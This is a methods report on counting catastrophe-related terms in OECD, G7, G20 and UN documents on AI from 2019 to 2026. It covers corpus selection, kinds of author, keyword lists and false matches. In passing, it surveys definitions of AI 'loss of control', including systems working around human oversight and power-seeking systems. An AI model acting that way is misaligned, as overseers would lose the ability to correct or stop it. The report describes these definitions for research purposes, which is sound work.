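# Counting catastrophic-risk terms in intergovernmental AI documents, 2019 to 2026

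## The texts, the terms and the reasons for counting

Intergovernmental texts on artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that states negotiate, commission or publish through bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. In May 2019 ministers at the OECD adopted what that organisation calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and many more documents have followed. Over the same years, people have publicly debated whether advanced AI could kill everyone or escape human control. To find out whether governments mention such catastrophes in these documents more often now than in 2019, someone could read them all, or use a computer to search for terms such as "extinction" and "loss of control" and count the matches. Counting takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it is less clear whether it answers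 the question.

Two earlier studies come close to this count. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library for mentions of all kinds of threats to humanity's survival and found that 67 of 97 concerned nuclear war. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, analysed 13 AI texts from European and global bodies, dated 2018 to 2025, and knew of no earlier systematic study of such texts over that period. However, they studied the issuing bodies' ideas of success with AI rather than catastrophic risk. Nobody seems to have published a count of catastrophe terms across OECD, G7, G20 and UN texts over time.

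### Who writes, and what consensus requires

The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. All of them sit on its Council, which issues its formal acts. Under the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), members make recommendations by mutual agreement. If a member abstains, the recommendation still applies to the others but not to that member.

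The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) began with four meetings of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of the member governments turned their output into a draft, which the Council adopted in May 2019 and revised in November 2023 and May 2024. It is not legally binding, but governments that sign up make a political commitment to try to follow it.

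The G7 is a much looser group. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), it has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. One member presides each year, hosts the summit and organises the meetings, while the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, prepare the final declaration. The presiding country also sets the year's priorities after consulting the other members, as Global Affairs Canada explains. The host therefore has considerable influence over which subjects the texts cover. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) points out that France, as host in June 2026, could have published extra declarations with the other members and partner countries, without asking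 the United States to sign. France preferred not to risk alienating President Trump, and a choice like this can exclude a subject before anyone drafts text on it.

The G20 brings in China, India, Russia, Brazil and other large economies, along with the European Union and the African Union. It too has a rotating presidency and takes no binding decisions. Its recent summits show that "the G20 agreed" may not mean that every member agreed. Envoys drafted the leaders' declaration for Johannesburg in November 2025 without American involvement, according to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott opposition* (2025). ISS Today's *On paper, it was Africa's G20* says that President Ramaphosa put the declaration to the leaders at the start of the summit, rather than at the end as is more usual, because he expected Argentina to reject it.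 Argentina did reject it, after the others had adopted it without objection. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reports that the American hosts of the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026 have left South Africa off the invitation list and added Poland. Two G20 declarations a year apart may therefore come from different sets of governments.

In the UN General Assembly, where 193 states can take part, a state or group of states sponsors a draft resolution, and delegates then spend hours on its wording. The Assembly adopts a text by consensus when it does so without a vote, so there is no consensus if 192 states agree and one asks for a vote. According to UN guidance for organisers of model conferences, roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. The same guidance warns that consensus is not unanimity. A state may dislike a paragraph, let the resolution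 through and explain its reservations for the record. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* describes a text at this stage as a careful compromise that no state would risk upsetting by openly contesting it.

All four bodies adopt wording that every participating government can at least tolerate. An alarming word in such a text is therefore fairly informative, since any one of those governments could have objected to it. Its absence is much harder to interpret, because either one determined objector or general indifference could explain it.

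### Four kinds of text

Some texts that carry the name of one of these bodies have not been through that process. Four kinds of text matter here, distinguished by who is responsible for the wording.

An agreed text is one whose wording governments negotiated and adopted, such as the OECD Recommendation, a UN resolution or a summit communiqué.

Appointed specialists are responsible for the wording of an expert report. An advisory body chosen by the UN Secretary-General published one such report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. Governments did not have to approve the text, so the body's members could write about dangers without negotiating the wording with 193 delegations, as a General Assembly resolution would have required.

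The staff of an international organisation write secretariat texts. In the file containing the OECD Recommendation, several pages of such text precede the part that the Council adopted. They give background on the history of the Recommendation and its revisions, and according to the cover, opinions in such additional material "do not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD Member countries". In the current version of the file, the phrase "generative AI" occurs six times in the background pages and not once in the adopted text. Counting the whole file would wrongly attribute those six uses to ministers.

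A chair's summary is an account of a meeting that its chairs issue and that the participants have not negotiated line by line. One example is the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), a chair's statement from a meeting in Cape Town. Chairs sometimes use this form when consensus fails. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that in the first days of September 2026, G20 members agreed to a statement on innovation that covered AI, but China accepted only part of a separate statement from the finance ministers, which went out as a chair's statement.

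Anyone counting alarming words in these documents has to sort them by kind of author first. If a body published mostly communiqués up to 2022 and then commissioned a long expert report, its use of the word "catastrophic" might rise sharply even though no government had changed its mind or its language. Golpayegani and colleagues put *Governing AI for Humanity*, the OECD Recommendation and the European Union's AI Act into one collection, which is reasonable for a study of themes but would mix several kinds of author in a word count.

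### What the terms mean

Extinction is the simplest of the terms: the death of every human being, from whatever cause.

Existential risk is a broader term. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to threats to the existence of humanity as a whole, to humanity's lasting disempowerment, and to a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from. On this definition, many people could survive an existential catastrophe. Some writers instead define the term by the amount of future value that humanity would lose. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this second definition rests on ethical assumptions that most people do not hold, including a utilitarian and longtermist outlook, which gives great weight to the very long-run future. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of the whole debate about AI and existential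 risk, worry that the usual way to quantify a risk, multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, gives little help when the loss would fall on all of humanity and the scenarios are speculative.

Catastrophic risk is broader still and has no clear lower limit. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature on major worldwide disasters, up to and including extinction, but without the word "global", "catastrophic" can also describe a burst dam. The term does not specify a cause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists war between great powers and the misuse of AI to make biological weapons among the routes to catastrophic harm, and neither requires an AI system to disobey anyone.

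Those three terms describe how bad an outcome would be, while loss of control describes how it might come about, with people no longer able to direct or stop an AI system. The damage could range from trivial to total, and authors disagree about how severe a case must be to count. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found no common one. At the mild end, they quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which a system qualifies if it deviates from its operators' rules. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses the term only for systems that operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. At the far end, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines loss of control as AI disempowering humanity, with extinction the likely result.

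Stix and colleagues propose grading the cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They call events that are fairly easy to contain "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and their example is human extinction.

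A second disagreement is over what an AI system has to do for loss of control to occur. The International AI Safety Report, a large expert assessment, separates active loss of control, in which systems work around or against human oversight, from a passive form, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the passive form. It defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and it concentrates on power-seeking systems.

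These choices change what a reader finds in a policy document. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which sorts the provisions of national policies, defines loss of control to include systems that people cannot reliably interrupt or shut down and systems that recursively improve themselves. A clause about shutting down a misbehaving system could fit that definition without containing the words "loss of control". The OECD Recommendation has a clause of roughly this sort, on overriding and decommissioning AI systems, which a search for the phrase would miss. The phrase also has older uses outside AI. Stix and colleagues found it in official American documents on skidding cars and leaked personal data.

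### From words to data

Text-as-data researchers study documents by counting or classifying their words and passages. To count terms, a computer splits a file into words, compares them with a list and adds one for every match, or hit. A search for words beginning with "catastroph" will pick up both "catastrophe" and "catastrophically". Because the computer matches characters rather than meanings, a hit counts the same whether the sentence is about flood insurance, AI wiping out humanity or ministers denying that AI poses any catastrophic risk. The main advantage of the method is that anyone with the same files and list should get the same number, whereas two people reading for general impressions may reach different conclusions.

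A researcher who finds a term in a document still has to judge what it means there, and defend that judgement. Bareis and colleagues did this with academic papers. They searched two databases for articles that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and had 188 left after removing duplicates. After reading the abstracts, and then the remaining articles in full, they kept 81. Some of the rejected articles mentioned existential risk only in passing, which is a problem in policy documents too. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers 684 documents of the US federal government, and most of those that mention a given risk devote no more than a few sentences to it. To say that a document's writers took the danger seriously, a researcher needs the passage around the term and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as serious.

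### What a count is for

The least demanding use of counting is to describe how often particular words occur in particular documents. This requires a fixed set of documents, clean files and a published list of words. Boyd and Wilson's 67 out of 97 is a claim of this type, and readers can check it against the library.

Comparing bodies or years also requires documents that are alike in everything else that affects their wording. They should be of the same kind and on similar subjects, and the researcher has to allow for their length. The G20 finance ministers' text of September 2026 contained 41 commitments, of which the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted one on AI and another related to it. The group attributes this to the finance ministers largely leaving AI to the innovation ministers, who were meeting nearby the same week. Comparing that text with an OECD document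 devoted to AI would make the G20 look uninterested in the subject, when its members had divided up the work.

The most ambitious use of term counts is to infer how a text was drafted, and this is easy to do without noticing. Boyd and Wilson took the scant mention of dangers other than nuclear war to imply that the UN gave them inadequate attention. They may well be right, but nuclear weapons also have treaties, review conferences and committees that produce documents every year, so a high count for nuclear war partly reflects the number of meetings about it. Claims about who added or removed a word are even harder to support from a final text. China's objections to passages on trade imbalances and debt in the finance ministers' statement are known because the disagreement was public and reporters covered it. To show that a government had "extinction" removed from a communiqué, a researcher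 would need an earlier draft containing the word or an account from somebody who was in the room.

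## Choosing which documents to count

Before counting anything, a researcher has to choose a corpus, the fixed set of documents the computer will search. This choice can decide the result. Two people can search for the same words over the same years and find opposite trends because one collected summit communiqués and the other collected every report with "AI" in its title.

### From a question to a list of documents

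The researcher first defines the population, meaning all the documents that the conclusion should cover. Defining it as "OECD, G7, G20 and UN texts on AI" leaves some cases unclear. UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI might count as a UN text because UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. But UNESCO has its own member states and its own General Conference, which adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. The International AI Safety Report is also hard to classify. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, but none of the four bodies publishes the report.

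The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 also falls outside the population, because it came from the governments attending a British summit. According to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), a think tank's annotated register of AI documents, it was the first text in which the United States, China and the EU jointly acknowledged catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI. Leaving it out is defensible, but it means that a low count for the four bodies cannot show that governments have avoided such language everywhere.

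Inclusion rules are the tests a document must pass to be counted. Golpayegani and colleagues included formal policies, guidelines and regulations with an explicit focus on AI that major supranational bodies published between January 2018 and August 2025. The documents could be binding or non-binding and of any length. The dates are easy to apply, but "explicit focus" takes judgement. Their corpus includes a 2019 G20 ministers' statement on trade and the digital economy, in which AI is one subject among several. A stricter rule might require "artificial intelligence" in the title, while a looser one might accept any document with a paragraph on AI.

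Any rule for choosing documents should be written down before anyone searches them for "extinction", and it should not mention the words to be counted. If a researcher finds documents by searching for "catastrophic AI risk", most of them will mention catastrophe because of how they were chosen, so the result doesn't show how often governments discuss it.

The next step is to collect the documents, ideally from the issuing body's own website, and compare them with lists that other people have made. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has one such list. For the G7, it includes the October 2023 guiding principles and code of conduct for AI developers and the June 2025 leaders' statement on AI for prosperity. For the G20, it includes the June 2019 endorsement of the OECD's principles and the November 2024 leaders' declaration from Rio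 de Janeiro. If a new corpus omits one of these, the researcher should be able to point to the rule that excluded it.

The files will contain duplicates, few of them exact copies. A UN draft resolution and the version that the General Assembly adopts have separate document numbers and may differ by only a few words. The UN advisory body published an interim report in December 2023, nine months before its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. A program can flag such pairs by looking for long runs of identical words, but a person has to decide what to do with them. A count of what governments agreed should exclude the draft resolution. The interim report could reasonably be kept because it is a separate publication with its own date, provided the researcher treats other interim reports the same way.

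A study of change over time should count each version of a document under its own date. The OECD Recommendation exists in its 2019 wording and in two revisions. Golpayegani and colleagues list it under 2019, but the web address in their references leads to the OECD's page for the instrument, which displays the current text. Anyone who downloads that text today and labels it "2019" will misdate words that the Council added up to five years later. The count must also use one language. The UN issues resolutions in six official languages, and an English word list works only on the English text.

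Finally, each document needs a record of its date, issuing body, kind of text and length in words. The date can be ambiguous. The Trinity team's table lists UNESCO's Recommendation under 2022, when it was published, but the General Conference adopted it in 2021. Using the publication date makes this long document appear a year later on a yearly graph. Existing trackers have some useful fields to copy. The technology diplomacy tracker of ASPI, an Australian security think tank, separates finished "outcome documents" from ongoing processes, and AGORA, an American archive of AI governance documents, records the day its staff retrieved each text.

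### Archives and trackers

The OECD's online observatory, OECD.AI, has a Policy Navigator that covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its entries are initiatives, and many have no document that would belong in this kind of corpus. For example, the main list includes a project to mark open-ended exam questions with AI, and the category for intergovernmental frameworks includes a survey of AI skills by Cedefop, the EU training agency. Entries describe each initiative and may link to an official PDF, so researchers still have to collect the texts themselves.

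The navigator's page for the United Nations has four entries: the scientific panel, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Secretary-General's advisory body, and a 2011 set of principles on business and human rights. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel appears only as a reference in the panel's description. A count that treated this page as a full list of the UN's output on AI would therefore include no resolutions.

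National contact points and OECD analysts add and update the navigator's entries, and the dates on them can be years later than a document's publication. The British government published the first edition of its *AI Barometer* study in 2020, but the contact point added the entry in July 2025 and an analyst updated it that December. A graph based on entry dates would therefore show when documents were added to the navigator rather than when they were published.

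The UN Digital Library is a much better source for UN texts. Librarians in New York and Geneva maintain it and catalogue what UN bodies issue, including resolutions, drafts, reports, letters, meeting records and votes. Users can filter by issuing body, date and document type and open the full text in several languages. The library has no preselected set of AI documents, so researchers avoid a tracker's editorial choices but must make their own when they search. Its breadth is also a hazard, because a letter from one ambassador or a summary of a committee meeting carries a UN document number just as a resolution does. Coverage is less complete for agencies such as UNESCO, which has a separate document database.

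Since the G7 and G20 have no permanent secretariats, each host sets up a new website, and old ones tend to disappear. Two research groups at the University of Toronto keep online archives of leaders' and ministers' statements, arranged by year. The G7 archive goes back to the first summit in 1975. The archives provide the full text, but a researcher has to copy each document by hand or write a program to do it. The research groups also publish studies of whether members kept their promises. These studies quote the communiqués at length, and a program that doesn't exclude them will collect them along with the communiqués. The archives do not hold the negotiating drafts, and their collections of papers from lower-level working groups are less complete than those of the leaders' texts.

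AGORA, the AI GOvernance and Regulatory Archive, is the most convenient of these sources for counting words but probably the least suitable for this question. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Purdue University produce it. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, it covers laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. Human screeners decide which documents qualify. Anyone can download the collection in bulk as plain-text files, along with a table that divides the documents into short segments.

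AGORA focuses on the United States. Its staff aim to include every relevant federal law and regulation, enacted or proposed, since 2020, but they collect documents from elsewhere "ad hoc" and warn that this part of the collection may be neither comprehensive nor representative. MIT researchers, who used a language model to rate the archive's roughly 1,000 documents, say that most are American government proposals in English and advise against treating the collection as a picture of AI governance worldwide. We could therefore conclude nothing about the G20 if its declarations were missing from AGORA.

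Some of its conventions also affect a count. Screeners divide large laws that are mostly about other things, such as the annual US defence authorisation act, and enter each AI provision as a separate document, so one law can become many documents. Annotators mark tables of contents and explanatory preambles as "non-operative" and ignore them when they assign subject tags. This is sensible for American statutes, but in UN resolutions the concerns often appear in the preamble and the requests in the operative paragraphs. A researcher who filtered out the non-operative segments could lose the sentences that matter most. The Observatory also warns that the text files are unofficial copies and may be out of date.

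Smaller lists exist for particular purposes. The University of Edinburgh's *AI Policy and Law Landscape* (2025) lists sources for a proposed student project that would track how often, and in what context, key terms appear in AI policy. The project is close to this report's question, but the document contains only a plan and a reading list, with no results. The Hariri Foundation's register contains 103 documents, 65 from an original reading brief and 38 added later. They include statutes, General Assembly resolutions, World Bank reports and a study of AI's energy use. The foundation concludes that the global conversation has moved from catastrophic risk to access and capacity. It may be right, but the register is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the foundation assembled it for its own work on sustainable development and the people who chose the recent documents were looking for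 material on development.

### The Cambridge and Trinity corpora

Two academic teams have built collections that overlap with the one needed here, using very different designs. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024), in *Moving beyond competition*, gathered 714 documents at the University of Cambridge to look for areas where countries might cooperate on AI. The documents run from 2016 to March 2024. The OECD accounts for 363 of them, NATO for 145, the World Trade Organization for 143 and the UN for 63. Without NATO and the WTO, 426 remain, and 85% of those come from the OECD, so any average over them is close to an OECD average.

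The documents that the Cambridge team quotes show that its selection was broad. The OECD documents include a report on Thailand's education system, another on New Zealand's productivity and a secretariat note on competition investigations. The NATO texts are largely speeches and press conferences. The UN texts include press releases, letters from the British and Chinese ambassadors, and the summary record of a committee meeting. Many of these texts are mainly about subjects other than AI. The team's *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024), which covers the UN part of the corpus, acknowledges this and adds a separate step to pick out the passages on AI.

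*Moving beyond competition* mixes different kinds of text and, as a result, attributes words to the wrong speaker. It says the UN "explicitly declares" certain autonomous weapons unacceptable, but its source is a message from the Secretary-General to a conference in 2019. It also credits the UN as an organisation with the view that sovereignty "entails an obligation in its own right" in digital governance, but that sentence comes from a compendium in which delegations explained their individual positions. The member states had not agreed to either statement.

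Reproducing the corpus would also take work. Turobov and colleagues name the four databases they used but give no search terms, and their OECD link leads to a publications search sorted by relevance, an order that can change from month to month. They deposited lists of the documents, but the deposit for the UN part contains only the list, the labels ChatGPT generated and a readme file, so anyone who wanted to count words would have to collect the texts again.

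Golpayegani and colleagues, by contrast, used written inclusion rules and selected only 13 documents, which they have published as an open collection. Eight come from EU bodies, probably because the project grew out of the team's earlier study, *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), which covered only EU documents. The other five are the OECD Recommendation, the G20 statement of 2019, UNESCO's Recommendation, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the UN advisory body's final report.

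A corpus of 13 documents allows close reading, and lawyers and computer scientists on the team went back to the texts repeatedly. But an error about one document matters more in a corpus this small than it would in one of hundreds. The authors name the UN report among the six documents they coded by hand, while their table of the six lists the Council of Europe convention instead. This leaves the reader unsure whether anyone hand-coded the only text from the UN proper.

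Neither corpus includes G7 documents, so both omit the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. The Cambridge collection ends in March 2024, and the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on the 21st of that month. The collection therefore predates the Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity (July 2024), the Global Digital Compact (September 2024) and the resolution that set up the scientific panel (August 2025). The Trinity corpus covers those dates but contains no General Assembly resolutions.

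For the four bodies studied here, the Trinity corpus contains only two agreed texts listed under 2019 and one expert report from 2024. Any comparison between those years therefore also compares texts agreed by ministers with a report written by experts.

### False trends from a changing mix

The same problem can arise in a corpus of any size, and an invented example shows how large the problem can get. Suppose catastrophe terms get 5 hits per 100,000 words in agreed texts and 50 in expert reports, and neither rate changes. Experts write little in the earlier period and a great deal in the later one, while governments produce the same amount of text in both.

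| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed texts: words | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Agreed texts: hits | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed texts: rate per 100,000 words | 5 | 5 |
| Expert reports: words | 20,000 | 320,000 |
| Expert reports: hits | 10 | 160 |
| Expert reports: rate per 100,000 words | 50 | 50 |
| Everything pooled: words | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Everything pooled: hits | 14 | 164 |
| Everything pooled: rate per 100,000 words | 14 | 41 |

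Neither the governments nor the experts have changed their language, but the pooled rate almost triples, and a headline could truthfully report that intergovernmental documents mention catastrophe almost three times as often. If *s* is the experts' share of all the words, the pooled rate is 5(1 − *s*) + 50*s*, or 5 + 45*s*. The rate rises only because that share rose from 20% to 80%.

Pooling can also hide a real change. Suppose instead that governments double their rate from 5 to 10 while the experts' share of the words falls from 20% to 10%. The pooled rate is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14, the same as before. Counting the share of documents with at least one relevant hit, instead of the rate per word, does not solve the problem, because a long expert report has many more chances to include the word. Calculating a separate rate for each kind of text avoids both errors.

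There is good reason to expect such a shift at the UN. According to the Hariri Foundation's summary, the August 2025 resolution requires the scientific panel's 40 members to produce an annual report and shorter thematic briefs. The Global Dialogue also meets annually and ends with a summary by its co-chairs, with no negotiated outcome. The UN has therefore committed to publishing expert reports and chairs' summaries regularly, whatever the General Assembly does.

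### Growing trackers, reprinted principles and buried paragraphs

Trackers create another kind of false trend because their coverage grows. AGORA's download was 27.5 megabytes in the May 2025 version and 33.3 megabytes in the January 2026 version, about a fifth larger. File size is only a rough guide to the number of documents, but any increase in hits between the two versions would partly reflect the staff's progress in adding documents. Counting by the date of each document instead of the date of its entry only partly solves this. The staff have concentrated on high-profile documents and on those that current users want, so older years may contain mainly texts that later proved important, while the latest months are still incomplete.

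*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built on 947 AGORA documents. When a question concerned a policy that the archive did not yet contain, the system often retrieved an older, related document and gave a confident wrong answer. A word count gives even less warning of a missing text, because it returns zero. Researchers should at least name the version of the archive they used, keep a fixed copy, and check the final months against the issuing bodies' websites.

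Reprinted passages also complicate the count. The G20 ministers' statement of June 2019 has an annex of AI principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation of the previous month, and the Trinity corpus contains both documents. If the OECD text had included the word "catastrophic", the G20 annex would have repeated it, and a count would show two bodies using the word within weeks of each other, although only one had drafted the passage. Deleting the annex would hide the fact that the G20's members accepted the wording, including China and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD. But counting it as new would exaggerate how many groups had independently chosen the word. It seems best to mark reprinted passages and give the total with and without them.

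Annexes can also contain text that the issuing organization didn't write. Governments send the UN letters with national position papers attached, and the UN circulates both under its own document number. If the attachment stays in the file, one country's warning about AI will be counted as the UN's.

General communiqués with a paragraph on AI are probably the hardest case for the G7 and G20. If a 10,000-word leaders' declaration has one 150-word paragraph on AI, and that paragraph contains a single relevant hit, the rate is 10 per 100,000 words over the whole declaration and 667 over the paragraph. Both rates are correct, but the years in a graph would not be comparable if it used the whole text for one year and only the paragraph for the next. Counting the whole declaration also brings in hits on other subjects, such as famine.

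Counting only documents with AI in the title would avoid this difficulty but omit the Rio declaration entirely. It could also show a sudden rise in interest where only the format had changed, because the G7's leaders put AI into their main communiqué in some years and issued a separate statement on it in 2025. Extracting the AI passages from every general text takes more work but is fairer. The researcher might take each paragraph that contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI", together with any others under the same heading, since a paragraph about "these systems" may contain the warning without repeating the name of the technology. The researcher might also record the length of the extract alongside that of the full document.

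## Choosing which words to count

After choosing the documents, the researcher has to decide which words to look for. Experiments by King, Lam and Roberts in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017) suggest that people are very bad at thinking up words for collecting texts on a subject. Most people expect this to be easy because they use search engines every day. But King, Lam and Roberts point out that someone looking up the capital of Montana needs only one good page, while a researcher needs every text on the subject.

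### Seed words, stems and exclusions

A term list usually begins with seed words, the few that anyone familiar with the subject would name. "Extinction" is an obvious one here. According to *Extinction of the human species*, scholars who write about extinction risk often also discuss "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", so these are seed words too. A fourth, "loss of control", comes from the debate about AI.

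The core terms from the seeds are "extinction", "existential" (when it describes a risk or threat), words beginning with "catastroph", and "loss of control", along with "lose control" and "losing control". Governments can express the same worry without using any of these, so a separate list of near terms includes "severe harm", "controllability", "human oversight", "self-replicating" and "shut down". Near terms need their own total because many hits come from discussions of ordinary product safety, such as a clause on human oversight of medical software, which is no evidence that its drafters were thinking about catastrophe.

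Each entry also needs an exact form. The stem "catastroph" works well, but shortening "existential" to "exist" would also catch every mention of existing laws. Phrases are easier to miss than single words. A search for "loss of control" misses "loss of human control", and it can miss even the exact phrase in a badly converted PDF if a line ends after "of". Allowing an extra word or two in the middle of the phrase fixes the first problem, but the search then also matches "loss of quality control".

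Researchers can also exclude hits that appear near a particular word. For example, they might discard every sentence that mentions nuclear war to filter out texts on disarmament. That rule would delete what is probably the best-known sentence about AI and extinction, which calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the sentence in 2023, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) quotes it in full in its bibliography. If a search produces only a few dozen hits, reading them all is safer than writing exclusions.

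The publication should include the full list of search terms so that other people can repeat the search. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, mostly meets this standard. It names seven terms that the reviewers combined with "artificial intelligence", among them "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", and it gives their grounds for rejecting a result. But it presents the seven as examples, so the reviewers may have used others, and a second team following the same method could find a different set of articles.

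### Letting a computer suggest words

King and colleagues tested how well people choose keywords by giving 43 participants, mostly political science undergraduates at a selective college, a task based on 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". Participants could look at a sample of the posts, and had to list words that would select those about Obamacare, the American health insurance law, and exclude the rest. The median list had eight words, and no two lists were the same. Participants listed 149 different words in total, 66% of which were listed by only one person. In a similar exercise on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the figure was 59%.

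The choice of list also changed the findings. King and colleagues ran all 43 Boston lists and used a fixed dictionary to score the mood of the posts each one retrieved. Some lists made public discussion in the month after the attack look extremely negative, while others made it look fairly positive because they retrieved more expressions of community spirit. A researcher who tried only one list would have had no reason to suspect that another would give the opposite answer.

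The participants knew the missing words but could not recall them. Almost every word on the lists is recognisably related to its subject. King and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which showing people more than a few items from a set makes it harder for them to recall the rest. They therefore designed a procedure in which a computer proposes words and a person only has to recognise the good ones.

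The researcher starts with a reference set of documents that are certainly about the subject, and a larger search set that mixes relevant documents with many others. The computer trains classifiers, programs that sort documents into categories, to tell the two sets apart by their words. If a classifier wrongly assigns a search-set document to the reference set, the document probably resembles the reference documents, so the computer puts it in a target group. For every reasonably frequent word in the search set, the computer then compares how common the word is inside and outside that group.

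Suppose a word occurs in *a* documents of the target group and *b* documents outside it, while *c* target documents and *d* others lack it. With the settings that King and colleagues used, the word's ranking score is proportional to

*a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)! × *c*! *d*! / (*c* + *d* + 1)!

where *a*! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *a*, and 0! is 1. The score is high when knowing whether a document contains the word nearly settles which group it belongs to. Take 10 target documents and 50 others. A word found in 5 of the 10 and 15 of the 50 goes on the target list, because 50% is more than 30%, but it is a poor guide. A word found in 5 of the 10 and none of the 50 scores about 7,500 times higher.

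King and colleagues tested the ranking on posts about Boston, after removing the words "boston" and "#bostonbombings". With no human help, the computer's top 25 words for the bombings included "fbi", "bomb", "prayer" and "victim". Its list for unrelated posts included "celtic" and "sox", from the city's sports teams. It also included "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, which a person reading the lists would immediately recognize as an error.

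Intergovernmental texts are much longer than tweets. Thresher, the company where Lam worked, proposed research on extending the procedure to longer documents in *Methods for Signal Isolation Across Heterogeneous Document Sets* (2017). A simpler remedy is to treat each paragraph as a document. The reference paragraphs should then come from every year under study. If they all date from 2025 and 2026, the computer will suggest the vocabulary of those years, the search will find more matches in recent texts, and the researcher will report a rise. Vocabulary can change for political reasons while the subject stays the same. King and colleagues mention the American supporters of "gay marriage" who now call it "marriage equality".

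### False hits

A search for the core terms turns up many passages that have nothing to do with AI, especially in texts on disasters. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a briefing note that draws on a UN list of 302 hazards, uses the phrase "global and existential catastrophe" three times within a few sentences, once in the plural. Each use counts as two hits, for a total of six, and none of those sentences mentions AI. PreventionWeb's *Global governance and global catastrophic risks* covers the UN's readiness for dangers that include earthquakes, eruptions and tsunamis, and begins with the hope of avoiding another "catastrophic war" like the Second World War. "Extinction" usually refers to other species, as in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, which opens with the five mass extinctions.

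Restricting the corpus to texts devoted to AI would remove most such passages, but also the general communiqués of the G7 and G20. Requiring a document to mention both AI and existential risk would not help much. For example, the UN Secretary-General's *Our Common Agenda* (2021) would pass that test. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations*, a summary written for effective altruists, the Secretary-General treated biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced technologies as extreme or even existential risks, and separately recommended regulating AI. Somebody has to read the sentence around each "existential" to tell whether it refers to AI or to the climate.

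Of the looser search terms, "human control" is especially likely to produce false matches. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons use it to mean a person's authority over the decision to attack. A weapon could choose its own targets exactly as its makers intended, so a text that demands human control over it may not be about AI escaping its developers' control.

Some hits do concern catastrophic risk from AI but do not express the view of the body that issued the document. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, used the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. A search of the UN's record of the meeting would find "extinction", although the speaker was a British minister repeating an American non-profit's words.

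Speakers also raise a danger in order to dismiss it. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of transcripts from that month's debate, describes Israel and the UK as advocates of serious global action and Malta as completely dismissive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a position in between from Britain's House of Lords, which considered fears about "threats to human existence" exaggerated but thought that catastrophic risks, though less likely than nearer dangers, could not be ruled out. A search of that wording for the core terms finds the concession about catastrophic risks but misses the dismissal, because "existence" does not match "existential".

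A statement denying that AI poses a catastrophic risk is still about that risk, so it seems best to count it as relevant and record the speaker's position separately.

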